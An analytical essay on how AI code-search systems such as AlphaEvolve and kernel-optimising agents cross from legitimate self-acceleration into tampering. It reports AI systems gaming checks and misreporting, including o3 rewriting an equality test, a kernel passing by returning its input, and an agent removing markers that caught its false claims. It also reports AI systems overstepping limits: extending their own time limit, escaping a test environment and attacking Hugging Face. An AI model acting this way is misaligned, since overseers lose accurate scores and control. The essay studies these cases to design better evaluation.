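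Nobody had permitted these actions, and all of them had effects while the training or test was still running. The developers were not always the first to notice. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source, according to the timeline in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage.

Two of the four cases come from security tests, which ask agents to break into systems, so they are weak evidence of how often a kernel search would do the same. METR's finding about the scorer is more relevant to code search. In METR's earlier kernel test, o3 searched its own process's memory for the correct answer, whereas the agents in July left their test environment to look for information about how they were scored.

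## Where does legitimate self-acceleration end?

AlphaEvolve can rewrite its own prompts, which is generally considered acceptable. When the AI Scientist tried to extend its own time limit, its designers recommended stricter isolation. Both systems changed the conditions they worked under, so a useful boundary has to depend on something more specific, such as whether the search had permission to make the change, whether the result is what the user wanted, or how the change raised the score.

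### Permission

Under a permission rule, a change is legitimate if it stays within the editable code. This rule is easy to apply. AlphaEvolve's users, for example, mark the editable blocks, and a simple program could reject any candidate that changes code outside them. The rule also explains why it was wrong for the AI Scientist to extend the time limit, which it had no permission to change.

A search can be allowed to edit code that looks off-limits. When AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply matrices, it could edit the loss function, which measures how far the program's current answer is from a correct one. Novikov and colleagues show one change that added random noise to the target the program was trying to match. This was harmless because the evaluator did not use that loss. The evaluator rounded the numbers in the finished method to whole or half values, to rule out small errors,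 and scored the method by how many multiplications it needed.

Permission to edit a file doesn't make every edit legitimate. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged, which passed the output check because the test data contained no negative numbers. The exploit changed only the kernel's own file.

Engineers can set permissions on what a program does when it runs, as well as on its text. For example, they could forbid a candidate program from reading the evaluator's memory, opening files or starting other processes. Such a rule would have excluded o3's running-sum program, which searched the evaluator's memory for the correct answer. It would not exclude the ReLU kernel, which accesses only the data it is supposed to.

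### Intent

Another approach is to call a change legitimate if it delivers what the user wanted. This excludes the ReLU kernel, since anyone who asks for ReLU wants negative numbers to become zero. But the test is hard to apply, because users rarely know everything they want until they see a result that lacks it.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, an evolutionary search designed an optical system twice as good as an earlier method's designs, but one of its lenses was over 20 meters thick. In another, physicists wanted a low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the next result broke another law of physics, and they ended the collaboration. Both searches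 produced results that scored well but that experts could reject at a glance.

Kernels are harder to judge because reasonable users could disagree about whether to accept the same one. For example, a kernel might use lower precision. In TF32 mode, the GPU rounds each number before multiplying, which changes it by up to about 0.05%. Zhang and colleagues, who built KernelBench-Verified, consider the loss of accuracy negligible for neural-network inference, but a physicist whose simulation repeats the multiplication millions of times might not. A task that specifies 32-bit inputs doesn't settle whether the intermediate arithmetic can be less precise.

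Fixed input sizes raise a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues accept kernels that work only for particular input sizes but reject those that work only for particular values, because those don't generalize. This reason is incomplete, since a kernel for one size doesn't generalize either. A better reason is that users usually know the sizes in advance, because the model's design largely determines them, and a program can check the size before it runs the kernel. Nobody knows the values in advance, and a wrong answer may look just like a right one.

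The two practices are close enough that preventing one can hinder the other. To remove the hacks it had confirmed, the team regenerated the kernels from prompts that omitted the test inputs and their configuration, and none of the earlier hacks still worked. But those prompts also hide the data sizes, which a model needs to specialize a kernel in the way the team considers legitimate.

Extra memory use is the least visible of these drawbacks. GPT-5.5's kernels used less memory than PyTorch on 82% of the single operations but on only 36% of the complete models. Suppose a service generates answers for 32 users at once, and a new kernel needs so much memory that only 16 fit. While generating answers, the chip spends most of its time loading the model's parameters, which takes as long for 16 users as for 32. If the old kernel took 20% of each step and the new one were twice as fast, each step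 would take 10% less time. The user would have the faster kernel they asked for, but the service would produce about 44% fewer tokens per second.

### Causal route

The boundary could also depend on how the score went up. A gain would be legitimate only if it came from the candidate's own properties, such as moving less data, and not from the candidate's effect on the evaluator or the machine.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make this idea precise for agents that learn to take the actions that bring the most reward. An agent commits reward tampering when it inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid and receives

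reward = a · (diamonds in the goal area) + b · (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want a, the reward per diamond, to be 1 and b, the reward per rock, to be −1, so that the agent collects only diamonds. But two tiles in the grid control these values, and the agent switches a value between −1 and +1 by stepping on its tile. An agent that maximizes its reward sets both to +1 and collects everything. If it brings in one diamond and two rocks, it receives 3, while the intended reward is −1.

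Everitt and colleagues diagram such situations with arrows showing what can affect what. The designers want the action to change the grid and the grid to determine the reward. The tiles add another path, on which the action changes the reward function itself. For a kernel, the intended path goes from the code to its running time to the score, and the unwanted path from the code to the timer to the score.

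A diagram can prove that candidate kernels have no way to tamper with the timer, for example if the timer runs on a machine they cannot reach. If the timer and the kernel share a process, the diagram shows only that tampering is possible, though most candidates will never do it.

Applied to kernels, the paper's terms separate three kinds of case.

| What the candidate does | Term | Example |
|---|---|---|
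| Changes how the evaluator computes the score | Reward function tampering | o3 altered PyTorch's equality test so that any output passed |
| Changes the information that reaches the evaluator | Input tampering | CUDA-L1's kernels put work on extra streams, so the timer stopped early |
| Exploits a flaw in the score and leaves the evaluator alone | Gaming | The ReLU kernel returned its input |

The lower two rows are similar, and Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as a variety of gaming. The distinction still matters for the ReLU kernel because it would pass a strict causal test. The evaluator compared the right numbers and timed the program accurately, but the test data was flawed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that an agent with no reason to tamper can still pursue a badly specified reward.

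The causal test also depends on the other two. The grid alone doesn't show that stepping on a tile is tampering. Someone has to decide that the tiles represent the reward function and that the agent should leave them alone, and users often assume such conditions without stating them. DuoArchitect's agents rewrote their own quick tests with permission. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments removed the markers that detected its false claims, against instructions. In both cases, a program changed code that measured its work, and only the designers' conditions explain why the second was tampering.

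One remedy that Everitt and colleagues analyze is to make an agent judge every possible future by its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by switching the tiles, because it still judges the outcome by the old function. DuoArchitect does something similar by freezing each design and scoring it with a clean copy of the simulator.

The agent's current reward function may be wrong, though. In the grid, the agent starts with a function that rewards rocks, and a user is there to correct it. If the agent takes future corrections into account when it plans, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its function will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds. A code search should likewise be unable to change its evaluator, while engineers should remain able to correct it, as they have had to do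 several times with KernelBench.

### When the candidate and the evaluator share a machine

Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent acts on the world through well-defined channels. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain why this assumption fails for an agent that is part of the world it acts on. They compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he can affect only through the controller and see only on the screen. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same kind of parts as her surroundings, with no controller or screen between her and them.

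A kernel heats the chip, fills the caches and competes for memory bandwidth, although engineers tend to treat it only as something that turns inputs into outputs. GPUs can lower their clock speed when they get hot, so a kernel can slow down a baseline that runs right after it. If the kernel takes 1 millisecond and the baseline normally takes 1.5, a clock that is 4% slower during the baseline's run would raise the apparent speedup from 1.5× to 1.56×. This can happen even if nobody wrote the kernel to do it, and rules about files or memory would not prevent it.

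On a shared machine, every candidate affects its evaluator a little. Engineers can block some of these effects with separate processes and reduce others by letting the chip cool or alternating the order of the runs. They then have to judge how much of the rest to tolerate, because that limit can't be derived from any definition of tampering.

Demski and Garrabrant also ask how to make one part of an intelligent agent do a task rather than convince the other parts that it has. A simple version of this problem arises in kernel evaluation. Giving the part the whole system's goal would solve it, but a part is useful because it handles a smaller problem than the whole. A kernel search can't test every kernel by training a new Gemini, so it measures each kernel's running time and checks its output.

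The risk grows with the range of programs the search can write. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a sufficiently rich space is bound to contain some elements that work against the searcher. A complete program with access to memory, files and the network has far more room to do this than a rule that returns three tile sizes. A search that may edit more of its own machinery can find larger speedups, but it also needs a better evaluator.

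### Does every search have a reason to take more computing power?

A search can get answers sooner by making its code faster or by using more machines. Doubling a program's speed and doubling the number of GPUs can both halve the elapsed time, so they get the same score if the score is based only on elapsed time.

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that this problem is general. Sufficiently advanced AI systems, he argues, will have certain tendencies, or "drives", unless their designers explicitly counteract them. These include drives to acquire resources and use them efficiently, because space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal. The transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He predicts that, unless its designers are careful, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself,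 try to steal resources, and treat any barrier as another problem to solve.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) makes a related claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. He also points out that an agent may never finish even a modest goal. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips could keep using more resources to check that it has made 32.

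A kernel search could likewise keep repeating its timings. Averaging n independent measurements divides the random error by √n, so if one measurement has an error of 1%, 100 measurements reduce it to 0.1% and 10,000 reduce it to 0.01%. If using computing time carried no penalty, the search would always have some reason to measure again. Bostrom's argument depends on this condition, that the agent faces no relevant penalty. Penalizing the search for every accelerator-hour would therefore weaken the incentive, and would also reward faster code over the use of more machines. The penalty works only if all the computing time the search can use is counted.

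#### An objection, and what selection can do without an aim

Omohundro's argument applies to systems that choose actions to achieve a goal. The objection is that a program selected by its score has no goal that more computing power could serve. A kernel may contain code that takes extra memory, but it doesn't choose to take it, and AlphaEvolve's loop repeats the same steps however scarce machines are. Omohundro mentions genetic algorithms among the techniques that could produce a goal-seeking system, but using one doesn't give a program goals.

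The reply is that selection can produce the same behavior without an aim. Everitt and colleagues even define an instrumental goal without reference to motives: an agent has one if it can cause an event and the event raises its reward. Lehman and colleagues describe evolved programs that had no language model to plan for them and still got around limits and tests:

- Researchers limited how much processor time a program could use. Evolution produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping did not count toward the limit.
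- An evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that program and the others in its population.
- In a tic-tac-toe tournament on an unlimited board, one player won by making moves extremely far away. Its opponents tried to store a board that large, ran out of memory and crashed.

In a fourth case, programs behave differently during a test. Ofria wanted to stop self-copying digital organisms from evolving to copy faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop copying until the test was over. When he made the test's inputs resemble the normal ones, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying.

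An organism that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing one test. It would pass ten independent tests only about one time in a thousand. Ofria solved the problem by tracking how fast each line of organisms copied itself in the normal environment, so the organisms had no separate test to recognize.

These anecdotes can't show how often such things happen, because Lehman and colleagues chose the best of 90 submissions. The exploits were also simple and raised the score immediately. Taking over another computer usually requires several steps, such as finding a password, logging in, starting a job and collecting the result. If each of these four steps had a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in a random program, and only all four together raised the score, they would appear together once in a trillion programs.

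Blind selection can therefore easily produce a program that takes more memory or processor time on its own machine, but it is very unlikely to produce one that seizes a data center. An LLM makes the four-step sequence more likely because it can write every step in one answer. The objection is strong for a search over ranking formulas, but it weakens when the candidates come from agents that can plan and use a network. For those agents, the July attack on Hugging Face is more relevant evidence than any result from digital evolution.

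### Four questions

A test based on permission would allow the ReLU kernel, one based on intent is vague about memory, and one based on the causal route depends on what the designers meant to keep fixed. The three tests work better when combined into four questions about each change. These questions are a proposal that no organization has adopted as a standard.

- **Was the component open to change?** This covers the code itself and whatever it affects while it runs. A search may ask for more time, but it may not give itself more.
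- **Does the gain survive independent measurement?** The measurement needs a fair baseline and data the search has not seen, and neither the search nor the candidate should be able to influence it.
- **Did the change take effect before review?** The reviewer can be a person or an automatic test that the search does not control.
- **Who bears its costs?** These include lower accuracy, extra memory, lost computing time and the risk of failure. The people who bear them may not be the people who gain.

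A search oversteps if it changes a closed component, even for a large gain. Even when a change is clearly permitted, the speedup is false if it disappears under independent measurement. Timing and costs mostly determine how much checking a change needs and who has to agree to it.

| Case | Open to change? | Does the gain survive? | In effect before review? | Who bears the costs? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
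| Scheduling rule | Yes | Yes, by Google's own measurements | No | Everyone with jobs on the fleet | Legitimate |
| Tiling rule | Yes | Probably, but Google gives no separate figure for held-out shapes | No | Users whose matrix shapes it handles badly | Legitimate |
| ReLU kernel | Yes | No, it fails on negative numbers | No | Anyone who relies on its output | False speedup |
| Fixed-shape kernels | Yes | Yes, for those shapes | No | Users with other shapes | Legitimate if users know the limits |
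| Lower precision | Yes, unless the task sets the precision | Only if the baseline may use it too | No | Users of the less accurate results | Legitimate if those users agree |
| Self-chosen proxy | Yes, in DuoArchitect | Only where a full test confirms it | Yes | The search's owners, who may lose good designs | Legitimate as a filter |
| Extended time limit | No | No, the experiment is no faster | Yes, if the attempt had succeeded | Whoever needs or pays for the machines | Overstep |

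The same change can fall under different rows of the table depending on the circumstances. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to evolve search programs for some mathematical problems, and gave each program a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. A program that gave itself 2,000 seconds could find a better solution without being a better program, and the search would then build on that program. If the researchers gave every program 2,000 seconds, the comparison would be fair again.

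Whether a self-chosen proxy is legitimate depends just as much on how the system uses it. If DuoArchitect's developers saved time by dropping the fixed test that decides which designs survive, the agents would be grading their own work, even though their code would be unchanged.

### Approved changes that affect a whole fleet

The scheduling rule does well on all four questions, but it could do more damage than any other change in the table. A bad scheduling rule affects every job on the fleet at once, including the jobs engineers would run to find out what went wrong, whereas a bad kernel slows down or corrupts only the programs that use it.

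An average gain can also hide losses. If the formula recovered 1% of capacity on nine-tenths of the machines and lost 2% on the rest, the average would still be 0.7%. Novikov and colleagues report only the average, and do not mention a small trial before the full rollout. In a fleet of a million machines, a trial on 1% would put 10,000 machines at risk and show whether any type of job had to wait longer.

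The people who run those jobs did not individually approve the formula. Asking all of them would be impractical, so Google has to decide for them, as is normal for shared infrastructure. This makes it more important to ask whether the formula leaves some users worse off, because those who lose a little may never learn why.

AlphaEvolve can run on machines that Borg assigns, so a scheduling rule could in principle favor the search that produced it. The published formula leaves little room for this, because none of its inputs identifies the job's owner. The simulator also scored the formula on capacity across the fleet.

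Suppose engineers added the job owner's name to the inputs and scored each formula by how quickly AlphaEvolve's own evaluations finished. The search could then evolve a formula that gives those evaluations the best machines. Every edit would be permitted because it stayed inside the editable function, the measured speedup would be real, and an engineer might review the formula and approve it for release. The problem would show up only in the effect on everyone else's jobs, which would get the machines that were left.

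The next search for a scheduling rule would probably start from AlphaEvolve's formula and learn from records of a fleet that the formula had scheduled. After several rounds, engineers might no longer know how the fleet would perform under a human-written rule. Google could keep an older rule on a small, randomly chosen group of machines as a baseline. Those machines would waste some capacity if the new rule is better, but they would provide an independent measurement.

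### Changes whose effects arrive later

Reviewers can approve a change without examining all its consequences. The tile-size rule is easy to review because a faster kernel that computes the same product changes only how long it takes to train the next Gemini. A kernel with lower precision could change the model itself. If the rounding made that model slightly worse at writing code, later searches using it would need more candidates, and the extra searching could outweigh the time saved in training.

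No test of the kernel alone would reveal this. A direct test would train two large models, one with each kernel, and compare the searches they produce, but this would use far more compute than most kernels save. Engineers can compare two small models instead, but that is also a proxy. They would have to release the change before they knew its full effect, so they need a way to undo it. They can easily restore the old kernel, but doing so doesn't reverse the effects of rounding on a model that has already finished training.

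The number of changes matters too. If a search proposes 200 kernels a week and engineers can review 40, the company can hire more reviewers, adopt fewer kernels or let an LLM do the reviewing. An LLM reviewer is the cheapest choice, but if the same model wrote the kernels, it may miss the errors it tends to make. A different model might catch some of those errors, but people would still have to check its verdicts. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the six kernels that both of their LLM judges had flagged and found that two were legitimate.

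In Google's attention project, by contrast, automatic tests checked every candidate and human experts reviewed only the final version. Human review therefore doesn't slow the search, but a person still checks the code before it reaches the machines the search runs on. This arrangement is harder to maintain when a search releases improvements continuously, because there is no single final version to review.
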